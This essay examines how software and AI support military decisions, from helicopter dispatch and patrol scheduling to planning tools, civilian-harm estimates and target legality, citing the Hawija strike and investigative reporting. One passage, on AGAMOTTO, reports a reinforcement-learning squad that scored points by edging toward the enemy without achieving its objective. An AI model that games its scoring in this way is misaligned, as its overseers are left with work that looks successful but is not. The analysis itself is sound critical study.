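Base 1 has the lower average because it is close to A and B, while Base 2 leaves nobody waiting longer than 30 minutes. Church and ReVelle's method doesn't determine which base is better, because moving the time limit from 20 minutes to 30 reverses the ranking. An average lets quick rescues at A offset a slow one at C, and a commander could reasonably refuse that trade if soldiers at C would bleed to death in 50 minutes.

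Kerbusch, Keijser and Smit, in *Roles of AI and Simulation for Military Decision Making*, note that the "best" assignment of scarce forces may mean the most effective, the safest, the most robust or the most flexible. They argue that using software to help prioritise targets forces decision-makers to state their preferences, which makes the decision easier to trace. The same applies to choosing a base, where an officer who picks base 1 out of habit may never notice that he has accepted a 50-minute wait at C.

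### Which helicopter to send

A helicopter covers the area around its base only while it is there, so sending the nearest available helicopter to each call can be a mistake. Suppose a soldier with a minor wound is 10 minutes from the northern helicopter and 20 minutes from the southern one, and there is a 20 per cent chance of an urgent call from the north before either could return. The northern helicopter would reach the urgent casualty in 10 minutes and the southern one in 35. Sending the northern helicopter now saves the lightly wounded soldier 10 minutes but adds 5 minutes (0.2 × 25) to the expected wait for urgent help. It is the better choice only if a minute of waiting for an urgent casualty counts for less than two minutes for a lightly wounded one.

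Researchers model the dispatch of medical evacuation helicopters as a Markov decision process, in which each choice affects what may happen next and the software looks for the rule with the best total result over time. In *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Military Medical Evacuation Dispatching Policies* (2021), Jenkins, Robbins and Lunday tested such rules on 30 versions of an invented campaign in southern Azerbaijan. Their best method beat the rule of sending the nearest helicopter in 27 of them. In the main version, it cut the average response time for life-threatening calls by 39 minutes. The researchers chose the simulation's call rates, and a real campaign would produce a different pattern of calls. A headquarters could at least compare the forecast calls with its own log every week.

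Response times also have a plausible link to lives saved, and few military objectives can be checked against that outcome. In 2009 Robert Gates, then US defence secretary, ordered that helicopters bring critically injured troops to treatment within 60 minutes. Kotwal, Howard and colleagues, in *The Effect of a Golden Hour Policy on the Morbidity and Mortality of Combat Casualties* (2016), found that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 43 and that a smaller share of casualties died. Medical care also improved over the same years, so faster transport doesn't explain the whole fall in the death rate.

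### Patrols against an adversary who watches

Unlike accidents, attacks may happen at C because it is far from help. If C's share of casualties rises above about 39 per cent, and the ratio between A and B stays the same, base 2 also has the lower average time. An enemy who has worked out where the helicopter is can push C's share above that level.

Stackelberg security games include the attacker's choice in the calculation. The defender first commits to a pattern of patrols. The attacker observes the pattern, though not where the patrol will be on a given day, and then picks a target. The defender wants the pattern that minimizes losses when the attacker picks the target that is best for him.

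Suppose one patrol guards two airport terminals. An attack causes a loss of 6 at terminal 1 or 3 at terminal 2, but no loss if the patrol is there. If the patrol always stands at terminal 1, the attacker chooses terminal 2 and the loss is 3. If it splits its days evenly, the attacker chooses terminal 1 and the expected loss is again 3. The best plan puts the patrol at terminal 1 on two days in three, chosen at random. An attack on either terminal then causes an average loss of 2 (6 × 1/3 or 3 × 2/3), so the attacker gains nothing from watching the patrol.

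This plan caps the expected loss at 2 whatever the attacker wants. Software can reduce that loss by modelling his preferences, but the loss can be higher if the model is wrong. If the attacker valued the terminals equally, the defender could divide the days almost evenly, with slightly more at terminal 1. The attacker would then choose terminal 2, and the expected loss would be about 1.5. But if he wants to do as much damage as possible, he will attack terminal 1 instead, and the expected loss will be about 3.

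Milind Tambe and colleagues at the University of Southern California built software that applies this theory. Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using one program, ARMOR, in 2007 to schedule checkpoints on the approach roads and dog patrols in the terminals. The US Coast Guard began using another program, PROTECT, in the port of Boston in 2011.

Researchers cannot count attacks that never happened, so they evaluated the software indirectly. For Los Angeles, they calculated how ARMOR's schedules would fare against an attacker compared with uniformly random ones. For Boston, Shieh, An and colleagues reported in *PROTECT* (2012) that the weekly pattern in earlier patrols disappeared once the software was in use. A Coast Guard team playing the attacker also judged the new patrols a better deterrent. The Boston findings are good evidence that the patrols became harder to predict,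 but weaker evidence that the port became safer, because the team's judgement was an informed opinion and people supplied the values of the targets.

### From a commander's sketch to a detailed plan

A brigade's plan contains hundreds of choices about position, timing and supply, but its overall objective is much harder to write down, so planning software can leave the objective to the commander. CADET (Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool), a program funded by the US Army, started from a commander's sketch of the operation, typically two to 20 high-level tasks, and expanded it into as many as 500 detailed actions in about 20 seconds. It chose units and routes, scheduled movements, estimated losses and fuel use, and added likely enemy reactions and responses to them.

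In *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*, Kott, Budd and colleagues (2016) say they rejected game theory partly because it would have generated its own strategy, and they wanted software that carried out the commander's. They don't claim that CADET's plans are the best possible.

*AI on the Battlefield* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2002; journal version 2003) describes a test in which eight officers at Fort Leavenworth used CADET as part of a larger set of tools. After a day of training, the officers formed two groups of four. One group planned a brigade operation by hand and the other with the software, and the next day they swapped methods for a similar scenario. Kott and colleagues later described two teams of eight, but the 2002 paper is safer to rely on because it describes the groups in detail.

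The officers using the software changed only 10 to 15 per cent of the entries in the generated plan. Plans from the two methods had roughly the same forecast duration and losses, and the software could have saved several hours. Rasch and colleagues say the experiment was too small to support statistical claims. They also found no sign that the software made plans less imaginative, but the officers still invented the overall plan themselves, so the experiment had little chance of detecting such an effect. The low rate of editing may not mean that the officers agreed with the plan, because they had trouble reading the very detailed output and may have left entries unchanged that they hadn't taken in.

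A separate blind test used five brigade scenarios and nine judges, most of them serving officers. Kott and colleagues disguised some human plans as computer output and some computer plans as human work, complete with spelling mistakes. A retired officer had lightly edited the computer plans, which averaged 4.2 on a scale of 1 to 10, compared with 4.4 for the human plans. A computer plan took about 0.4 person-hours, and a human plan took an estimated 16.

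Each judge saw four plans, so there were only 36 sets of grades, with a standard deviation of about 2. If half the sets were for each kind of plan, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.3, so the test could have missed a real difference of a full grade in either direction. The saving in time is far too large to be due to chance.

The judges graded the plans on correctness and feasibility, on completeness, and on how they compared with ordinary Army work. Some experienced planners had worried beforehand that an enemy would find computer-made plans easy to predict. The test provides little evidence about this because none of the judges played the enemy.

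### The DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of comparisons called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. DASH 2, held that summer, was about matching aircraft and weapons to targets. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude recalls that the software took roughly eight seconds to produce ten options, while the human team took 16 minutes to produce three. Not all of the software's options were workable. Claude gives the example of an infrared-guided weapon recommended for use in cloudy weather.

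Other accounts give very different numbers, partly because they count different things. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports 30 times more options than human-only teams produced. The US Department of War reports that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At ten options every eight seconds, the software would produce 4,500 in an hour, which is fairly close to 6,000. At three options every 16 minutes, people would produce about 11, so the software produced several hundred times as many options per hour. The factor of 30 is much lower, but it would fit if people produced about ten options for each problem and each vendor produced about 300.

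The accounts of quality are easier to reconcile. The Department of War describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance", which is compatible with Claude's complaint if people also made many mistakes. It adds that in one case a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. At 70 per cent, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 invalid ones that someone would have to find.

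In September 2025, DASH 3 set broader problems, such as rerouting aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled warship. Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the software took under one minute and people took about 19. It also reports that the software was up to 90 per cent faster, which would mean about two minutes rather than under one. Of the plans people made, 48 per cent were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 97 per cent for the best tool.

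Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) describes the conditions behind those percentages. Only one of several tools achieved the 97 per cent, and its developers had cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted the written guidance into a form it could use. The human planners were working outside their usual specialities, under deliberate time pressure, with unclassified approximations of the data they normally rely on. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing material, and the best software retained it while people forgot parts of it.

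The test compared the best of the tools, after careful preparation, with typical human performance in bad conditions. It was still a reasonable test, because real staffs also face unfamiliar problems under pressure. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating options is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

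The DASH 3 simulation did not fully include weather either, although weather was what made the option bad in Claude's DASH 2 example. Staff added its effects by hand, for instance by closing an airfield. The 97 per cent figure is therefore not evidence that the tools had learnt to avoid using infrared weapons in cloud. Ohlund says his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, but a plan with no invented facts can still fail because an aircraft runs out of fuel.

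### Language models and learned planners

Staff officers have also begun to plan with large language models. Writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, three officers from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division describe one case. During an exercise in Louisiana, a tool transcribed 20 minutes of the staff's discussion, and 30 minutes later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade's order, in the correct format. The officers had already talked through what the brigade would do, so the case mainly shows that the AI tool can draft an order.

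Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment closer to planning. At the US Army's Command and General Staff College, language models supported staff wargaming, in which officers test a plan by working through the enemy's likely responses. The article presents the experiment as a model for the wider Army. However, participants wrote both accounts, and a staff's enthusiasm for a tool is weak evidence that its plans are good.

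Gallitelli (2025), an Italian army major, is more cautious. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, he examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that uses a language model to draft courses of action, and warns against relying too heavily on quantitative measures.

An experiment with another kind of software illustrates his warning. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) used reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions in a simulator and learns which ones earn points. A squad of about ten soldiers had to destroy an enemy squad of similar size in a digital copy of a training village in California. The software earned 5 points for destroying the enemy squad, plus 0.45 for each enemy soldier killed, while friendly losses reduced its score. It also earned 0.002 for each decision that brought the squad closer to the enemy.

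Training took just under four hours, within Corbett's six-hour limit, and the average score levelled off at 7.75. But the squad never killed anyone. Corbett attributes this to the software settling too early on a locally good solution. The scoring may have favoured that solution. Apart from kills, the squad could gain points only by approaching the enemy, and because an attempt could last 5,000 decisions, edging closer could earn up to 10 points. Killing ten enemies would add 9.5, but it would risk losses and end the attempt.

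The highest-scoring of Corbett's four variations averaged 8.66, also with no kills. The squad killed enemies only in a version where he had removed some of the points for kills and losses. That version averaged 2.04, but its score is hard to compare with the others because the scoring rules were different.

Corbett could see that the plan had failed because it is easy to check whether a plan achieved the objective "destroy the enemy squad". A similar flaw in the scoring of a plan to deter an adversary could go unnoticed for years. He now proposes to begin training with the leader's own plan and let the software improve on it, but he has not yet tested this approach. As with CADET, a person would still provide the basic idea of the operation.

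### What "viable" leaves to the commander

Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense defines "viable and tactically valid". Ohlund says the software took into account risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and the routes, which gives some idea of what the phrase means. Assessors could check much of this against the briefing material, for example whether a missile has the range to reach its target or a tanker arrives before the bombers run short of fuel. If that is what they checked, they were mostly judging whether a force could carry out the plan, much as CADET's judges did when they graded feasibility, and a feasible plan can still be a poor way to fight.

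US Army doctrine requires a course of action to be suitable and acceptable as well as feasible. A suitable course of action would accomplish the mission as the commander intends, and an acceptable one offers an advantage that justifies its cost and risk.

Suppose a staff has three feasible plans for taking a bridge. Plan X takes 6 hours with 40 expected casualties, plan Y takes 10 hours with 25, and plan Z takes 12 hours with 30. Software can discard Z because Y is faster and has fewer expected casualties. Choosing between X and Y means deciding whether saving four hours justifies 15 more expected casualties, and that depends on what the bridge is for. If a battalion cut off on the far side will run out of ammunition in eight hours, Y takes too long. If the government wants the bridge to bargain with in talks next week, the four hours matter very little. The casualty figures are also uncertain,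 and if each could be wrong by 20, the apparent difference in casualties between the plans may not exist.

Faster software makes it harder to keep this choice with the commander. He can compare three plans himself, but if the software produces 300, something has to rank or filter them before he sees them. The ranking formula will include a weight, like *w* in the convoy example, that sets how many casualties a given saving in time is worth.

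Commanders don't usually make such choices by formula. Søren Sjøgren interviewed 30 current and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers, and concluded in 2022 that they make key planning decisions through professional judgement, discretion and intuition. But Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed in 2009 that it can be trusted only where situations have some regularity and people have had the chance to learn it from feedback. A general may face a choice like the one between X and Y only once in a career and will never find out how the other plan would have gone.

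The case for leaving the decision to him is therefore that he knows why his superiors want the bridge, or can ask them, and has to answer for the casualties, not that he forecasts better than the software.

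## How far can civilian harm be calculated in advance?

Before attacking the ammunition depot at the edge of the town, a commander needs a collateral damage estimate. The estimate combines the weapon's effects, which armed forces can test repeatedly, with a guess about who will be in nearby homes.

The most detailed public guide to combining calculation with judgement is the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). American commands now use a later, classified edition, according to the trade publication Defense Daily. The French armed forces' doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), describes its own method as a tool to support decisions rather than a restrictive framework. The Joint Chiefs similarly write that nobody should use an estimate as the sole reason to delay an attack on a lawful target.

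### From a radius to a casualty figure

The analyst first confirms that someone has identified the target and that the rules of engagement allow an attack on it. If either condition is not met, the analysis stops. Otherwise the analyst draws a hazard area around the target. Its size depends on how far the weapon's harmful effects reach and on the likely errors in aiming the weapon and locating the target. If the area contains no civilians or protected objects, the estimate is "low" and the work is usually finished. If it contains any, the analyst moves to the next of five levels.

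| Level | What the analyst considers | What a "low" result allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One distance large enough for almost any conventional American weapon | Almost any of those weapons |
| 2 | Guided weapons in general | Guided weapons only |
| 3 | A particular warhead and how it is delivered and fuzed | That warhead, used in that way |
| 4 | How nearby buildings are constructed, and ways to contain the explosion | That weapon, under tighter restrictions |
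| 5 | How many civilians the attack is likely to harm | An attack within the casualty limit in the rules of engagement |

Each successive level usually shrinks the hazard area but further restricts the attack, making it more likely to fail or to endanger the attacking force. Some targets, including any that civilians also use, go to level 5 regardless of the earlier results.

People can still be hurt when the estimate is "low". At the first three levels, "low" means that an unprotected person outside the hazard area has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. At level 5, it depends on the casualty limit, so an estimate of three casualties is low if the limit is five and high if the limit is zero.

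The level 5 estimate comes from a short formula:

$$\text{casualties} = \frac{\text{affected floor area}}{1000} \times \text{people per 1,000 square feet} \times \text{casualty factor}$$

Suppose a two-storey workshop near the depot measures 50 by 30 feet, for 3,000 square feet of floor in total. Half of it lies in the hazard area. The analyst takes an estimate of four people per 1,000 square feet at night from a reference table, which puts six people in the affected half. The analyst then multiplies by a casualty factor, which is 1 if any part of the workshop lies in the inner half of the hazard radius and 0.25 if the workshop reaches only the outer half. The estimate is therefore either 6 casualties or 1.5, which the analyst rounds up to 2.

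Moving the aim point by a metre could switch the factor from one value to the other, although the real danger would barely change. The rule is crude because the Joint Chiefs want a method that analysts can repeat quickly, and without software if necessary.

The population figure is the weakest input. The tables list standard maximum densities for each type of building by day, by night and during special events, and analysts replace these with recent observations if they have any. If the newest image of the area is more than 90 days old, they must tell the commander about the added risk. The Joint Chiefs warn against ever presenting the result as a precise "casualty count".

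### What the estimate leaves out

The method assumes that the weapon works and that the crew delivers it as planned. It leaves out drivers and pedestrians whose presence nobody can predict. It also leaves out secondary explosions, such as those of stored ammunition or fuel, because the Joint Chiefs say nobody can consistently measure or predict them. The Joint Chiefs ask commanders to keep this extra risk in mind. For the depot, the calculation therefore includes the bomb's effects but leaves out any harm from the ammunition exploding.

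The weapon data mostly assume rolling ground and soft soil, and the Joint Chiefs note that effects can reach significantly further on flat, open ground. They also report that blast debris has proved a significant danger to civilians, but that nobody has yet characterised its effects.

Most of these omissions lower the estimate, but the tables use maximum densities, the radii allow for aiming errors, and analysts round up, all of which raise it. Nobody can tell from the doctrine alone whether the final estimate is too high or too low.

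A larger problem is that the calculation takes the target's identity as given. According to the Joint Chiefs, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. If staff mistake a family's house for a headquarters, the estimate may count the neighbours accurately but treat the family as the enemy. Better blast modelling would not have prevented one attack described in a government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. The letter reports an inquiry's finding that the building apparently held no guard post of the jihadist group ISIS and that civilians had access to it, so with hindsight it should not have been attacked.

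### Equal averages, different risks

Suppose two plans for attacking a depot would do the same military damage. Plan A would certainly kill 3 civilians. Plan B has a 95 per cent chance of killing nobody and a 5 per cent chance of killing 60, because a fire might reach a block of flats. Both plans would kill 3 civilians on average (0.05 × 60 for plan B). The plans therefore look identical if a staff officer reports only the average, and plan B looks harmless if the officer reports only the most likely outcome.

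A commander might prefer plan B because probably nobody would die, or reject it because 60 deaths could wipe out several families, overwhelm the town's only hospital and turn the population against his force. A formula could reflect either preference, but someone would have to choose the weight, as in the convoy example.

More surveillance could also improve plan B, but not plan A. If another day of surveillance would show whether the fire could reach the flats, the commander could cancel the attack in the dangerous case, and plan B's expected deaths would fall from 3 to 0.

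A headquarters that approves 20 independent strikes like plan B, each with a 5 per cent risk of disaster, has a 64 per cent chance of at least one disaster (1 − 0.95²⁰). Twenty strikes without a disaster would not prove that the risk was really 5 per cent. That result would occur 36 per cent of the time at that risk, and still 12 per cent of the time if the true risk were 10 per cent.

*Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) describes a related habit of treating certainty as a single threshold that evidence either meets or doesn't. A 5 per cent chance that the fire reaches the flats is too small to support saying that it will, but far too large to leave out of a briefing. It would be more useful to give the commander the chances of no deaths, a few deaths and many deaths, and the fact that separates the last case from the others.

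### Harm that arrives later

Civilians may also die weeks after an attack because it cut off their electricity, clean water or medical care. The American method covers some of this harm. Specialist agencies model chemical clouds and floods, and analysts add the resulting casualty estimates to the total. Attacks that could cause widespread or long-term damage to civilian health require a separate study.

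The ordinary formula, however, counts only people inside the hazard area. If planners cannot avoid damaging a civilian power line and nothing else is at risk, the Joint Chiefs' rules give a result of "5 low". Nobody occupies a pylon, so the formula counts no one, even if the line supplies a hospital.

Delayed harm also depends on what else has been damaged. Suppose the hospital's generator has fuel for three days. One strike cuts the main line, which engineers can repair in two days, and nobody dies. If a second strike destroys the repair depot, the repair takes six days and the generator runs out of fuel. Two analysts who each assessed one strike alone could both correctly report no expected deaths from power cuts.

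*Effect of the Gulf War on Infant and Child Mortality in Iraq* (Ascherio, Chase and colleagues, 1992) reports a household survey conducted after the 1991 war, in which bombing had badly damaged Iraq's electricity system. It found that mortality among children under five had roughly tripled, and estimated more than 46,900 excess deaths between January and August. It attributes the rise to the war and trade sanctions together, so the survey can't show how many deaths came from the loss of power, let alone from any one strike. An analyst can foresee that untreated water will spread disease, but forecasting the number of deaths means predicting repairs, aid, weather and later attacks.

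### The Hawija strike

On the night of 2 to 3 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed a warehouse complex in Hawija, in northern Iraq, where ISIS was building armoured car bombs. The official Dutch inquiry, the Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija (2025), reconstructed how the American-led coalition had estimated the civilian harm.

A first calculation with heavy bombs gave "5 high". The coalition was not allowing any expected civilian deaths, so planners changed the weapons to one heavier guided bomb and five smaller ones that produced fewer fragments. The new result was "5 low", with one expected civilian casualty by day (the site's guard) and none at night. Planners still expected damage to neighbouring business premises, some only 12 to 15 metres away.

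They knew that the site contained explosives. Material for a targeting meeting on 29 May recorded about six detections of home-made explosives in April and May, each from a few minutes of observation, but gave no quantities. It listed no legal or political concerns, and the only collateral concern it listed was warehouses to the east and west. The CIA had mentioned a residential neighbourhood. The commission couldn't establish whether this affected the choice of bombs, and one of the Dutch officers who reviewed the strike didn't remember any mention of the CIA in target discussions.

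The American commander approved the target that day. The approval board received an assessment that destroying it would "moderately degrade" ISIS's ability to make car bombs for the fighting around Bayji, the site of Iraq's largest oil refinery.

The coalition asked the Dutch to carry out the strike partly because they had the smaller bombs. Two Dutch officers objected to the planned time of 21:00, when people would be outside to cool off, and one of them recalled that worshippers might also be walking home from a mosque. An American planner at first resisted the change, which meant rearranging support such as a tanker aircraft, but then agreed to move the attack to 23:58. The later time was a precaution based on local knowledge that the casualty figure didn't include.

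The pilots released their bombs two minutes after midnight. The heaviest failed to explode. The first of the smaller bombs set off an explosion so large that smoke and dust hid the impacts of the other four. The pilots told the commission that they had never seen such a large explosion, and one was still surprised that ISIS had kept so much explosive in one place.

The strike killed at least 70 civilians. In a parliamentary debate in 2026, the Tweede Kamer member Piri put the number at 85. The Dutch public learned only in 2019 that its air force had carried out the strike.

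A government letter to the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, attributes the deaths to the secondary explosion. That was the physical cause, but in an addendum to its report, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026) traces the deaths to earlier failures. It concludes that intelligence services missed the large quantity of explosives, and that both Dutch and American personnel should have known that people lived as well as worked in the industrial zone. Displaced families had increased the number of residents.

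The commission finds that the American commander knowingly took a risk because he put great weight on stopping car bombs, which also often killed many civilians. It praises the Dutch officers for changing the time, but criticises the Netherlands for having neither an intelligence officer nor a legal adviser at the coalition's air command centre to review Dutch strikes.

The estimate's night-time figure of zero therefore made sense only if nobody slept nearby, and the estimate covered the bombs but not what they might set off. The 2015 American edition, issued six months after the strike, still excludes secondary explosions. Nobody could have accurately calculated the secondary explosion at this site without knowing how much explosive was there. But planners could have worked out how much it would take to reach the nearest homes, and asked the intelligence services whether the site might hold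 that much. Even a 5 per cent chance of 70 deaths would have raised the expected number of deaths from zero to 3.5.

Dutch F-16s used weapons more than 2,100 times during the campaign, according to a defence letter to the Tweede Kamer. The 70 deaths at Hawija average about one for every 30 uses, but that average does not describe the Hawija strike or a typical one.

### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

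Measuring how often estimates are wrong requires examining many strikes. For *The Uncounted* (2017), a New York Times Magazine investigation, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal spent 18 months visiting the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq. They interviewed witnesses, survivors and local officials, and examined bomb fragments and satellite images. They also compiled a systematic sample of 103 strikes in three areas and sent the coordinates to the coalition.

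About one in five of these strikes had killed civilians. By the coalition's count at the time, the rate in Iraq was about one in 157. In about half of the strikes that killed civilians, Khan and Gopal could find no ISIS target nearby. A spokesman for US Central Command replied that the coalition was conducting one of the most precise air campaigns in military history.

Three areas may not represent the whole of Iraq. Even if they do, sampling error means the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 12 to 28 per cent, but 12 per cent is still almost 20 times the official figure. The survey is strong evidence that the coalition undercounted civilian deaths, but weaker evidence about the accuracy of the analysts' forecasts, because a strike that killed two people would count as fatal even if the analyst had forecast exactly two.

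Khan examined the military's own reasoning more directly in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021), for the New York Times. She obtained more than 1,300 military assessments of reported civilian casualties, mostly from Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018, and the newspaper's reporting included visits to about 100 sites. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible.

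In July 2016, American special forces bombed what they took to be ISIS staging areas near the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar and reported killing 85 fighters. Khan found that the bombs had hit houses where families were sheltering at night and killed more than 120 villagers.

Misidentification appeared in 4 per cent of the military's files, but in 17 per cent of the incidents at the sites the paper visited, where it accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. Both percentages are well below the "most" in the Joint Chiefs' account, perhaps because people define misidentification differently. A Central Command spokesman told the paper that mistakes happen even with the best technology, and that the military tries to learn from them and regrets each loss of innocent life.

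The files all began with reports of civilian harm, so they cannot give an error rate for all strikes. They do show how an assessment after a strike can repeat an earlier error. If camera footage doesn't show the people in a building before an attack, analysts who use similar footage to decide whether anyone died may miss them too.

The evidence in Hawija was also incomplete. The Dutch defence ministry had told the commission that footage taken the morning after the strike no longer existed, but found it at an air base in 2025. The footage showed damage to the neighbouring residential areas as well as the industrial zone.

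### Estimating who is at home

Machine learning mainly changes the inputs to an estimate of civilian harm. A trained model can outline buildings in satellite images, classify them as likely homes or workshops, and count people in drone video. Analysts can then replace a standard population density with evidence about a particular street, which could improve the weakest part of the calculation.

In principle, a model could also learn from past strikes how wrong earlier estimates of civilian harm were, but it would need accurate records of the actual harm. If engineers trained it on records in which one strike in 157 killed civilians, when the true rate was one in five, it would greatly underestimate how often strikes kill civilians. Tests that used the same records would not reveal this error.

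A learned model's assumptions are also harder to question than a printed figure of four people per 1,000 square feet. The ICRC warns that these assumptions may overlook some civilians, such as people with disabilities, or police officers and others who carry weapons for legitimate reasons.

Militaries can also use phone data to estimate how many people are in a building. The New York Times reported in *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (2024) that Israeli officers in Gaza often estimated a building's occupancy from phone use in the wider neighbourhood instead of watching the building itself. Its reporters reviewed military records and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped to vet, approve or strike targets.

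Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine's *"Lavender"* (2024), describes a similar calculation. Software took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents believed to have left. If half were believed to have left, a house where ten people had lived was counted as holding five. One officer said they had bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it. The method as described is simple multiplication, but a more sophisticated model using the same data could also miss those families.

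If 70 people leave a neighbourhood of ten houses with ten residents each, the method estimates that three people remain in every house. But the remaining 30 may all have gathered in the one house with a cellar. The neighbourhood total would then be right, but the estimate would be wrong for every house, with nine empty and the tenth holding ten times as many people as estimated. Phone data also adds errors, since a power cut that leaves half the phones uncharged can look like half the population leaving.

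The Israeli military told the New York Times that it had changed its rules after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 but that its methods consistently complied with the law. In reply to the reporting on Lavender, it said that its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and collateral damage for each target. Such an assessment could still use a neighbourhood average, so the requirement doesn't show whether anyone checked the building itself. Neither investigation compares estimates with deaths across a representative set of strikes, so they show ways the method can fail but not how often it does.

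### What a proper check would need

According to Defense Daily, the US Defense Department says that its process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with data on weapons and strikes. The department does not appear to have published a broad comparison of its casualty estimates with independent counts. Such a comparison could help commanders as well as civilians. Defense Daily quotes an argument that recalibration could correct estimates that are systematically too low and relieve commanders of false concern where estimates are too high.

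Even accurate records of completed strikes would be hard to interpret, because commanders approve or reject attacks partly based on the estimated civilian harm. Suppose two houses each contain five civilians, and the analyst estimates two in one and eight in the other, so the average estimate is correct. If the commander rejects any attack with an estimate above four, he bombs only the first house, and five people die where he expected two. A method with no overall bias can therefore underestimate the harm from the attacks that take place. To measure this, investigators would also need the estimates for rejected attacks and a way to find out how many people were in those buildings.

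Checking an estimate of civilian harm requires staff who visit sites, speak to survivors and compare their findings with the original estimate. In March 2025 the ethics and law centre CERL (2025) cited press reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was moving to close the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm and its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence.

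## Can a system establish that a target is lawful?

The collateral damage estimate for the ammunition depot assumes that the building is an ammunition depot and that the law allows an attack on it. Cameras and trained models can help recognise the building, but the facts that decide its legal status may not appear in any image.

The ICRC and the Geneva Academy, a centre for the study of humanitarian law, illustrate the difference with a system that is 95 per cent confident that a person is wearing an enemy uniform. Even if that figure is accurate, it doesn't establish that attacking him would be lawful. The law protects him if he is badly wounded, trying to surrender or serving as an army medic. Raising the confidence about his uniform to 99.9 per cent wouldn't settle whether any of these applies.

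Recognition is also less reliable than the example suggests. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. Newer models may recognise objects much more accurately, but that alone would not establish that a target is lawful.

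### What the law requires

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but customary law binds them to many of the same rules.

An object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A bridge may meet both conditions while it carries the enemy's only supply route, then meet neither a few days later, once the front has moved and only farmers use it. A model could recognise the bridge perfectly each time without establishing whether it was a military objective.

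Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to cause military harm, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects. The act must also cause that harm directly and be meant to help one side against the other. A man digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb or mending a water pipe. A camera can detect the digging, but whether he keeps his protection depends on what he is doing and why.

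A soldier who has clearly surrendered, or is too badly wounded to fight, is protected as long as he does nothing hostile and doesn't try to escape. If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. A similar presumption covers objects that normally serve civilians, such as homes and schools. The US Defense Department long disputed that customary law requires attackers to presume civilian status when in doubt, but in 2023 it revised its manual to require them to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates a military objective.

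Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, argues that the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target covers every stage at which a mistake could endanger civilians. These stages include deciding that members of a certain group are lawful targets, choosing the signs for recognising them, and searching for a particular member. Careful legal work at the first stage will not protect civilians if pilots then fly so high that they mistake a nearby civilian factory for the one they are looking for.

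Wolf considers a precaution feasible, and therefore required, when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantage. Suppose a slower method would halve the number of civilians whom a system wrongly flags. If 200 of every 1,000 flagged people are civilians, the slower method spares 100 of them. If only 10 are, it spares 5, and a commander has a stronger argument that the delay isn't justified. On Wolf's reading, testing is itself a precaution, because nobody can make this comparison without knowing how often the system is wrong.

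### Signs that stand in for legal status

Software can sometimes detect the fact that makes someone a lawful target, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group during a battle. More often it detects a proxy, a sign that tends to accompany that fact. Wolf points out that a uniform is a proxy, because soldiers are lawful targets due to their membership of the armed forces, not their clothes. It is a very good proxy in a war between regular armies that require their soldiers to wear uniforms and enforce the rule.

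When fighters dress like everyone else, a system has to combine many weak signs to identify them. In one of Wolf's hypothetical examples, a person who shows all ten signs has a 90 per cent chance of being a fighter, and someone who shows nine may have an 80 per cent chance. Requiring all ten means fewer people are wrongly flagged, but the system misses every fighter who lacks even one sign.

The chance that a flagged person is a fighter also depends on how common fighters are. In a territory with 1,000,000 people, 30,000 of them fighters, a classifier that catches 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would flag 27,000 fighters and 9,700 of the other 970,000 people. About 26 per cent of those flagged would not be fighters.

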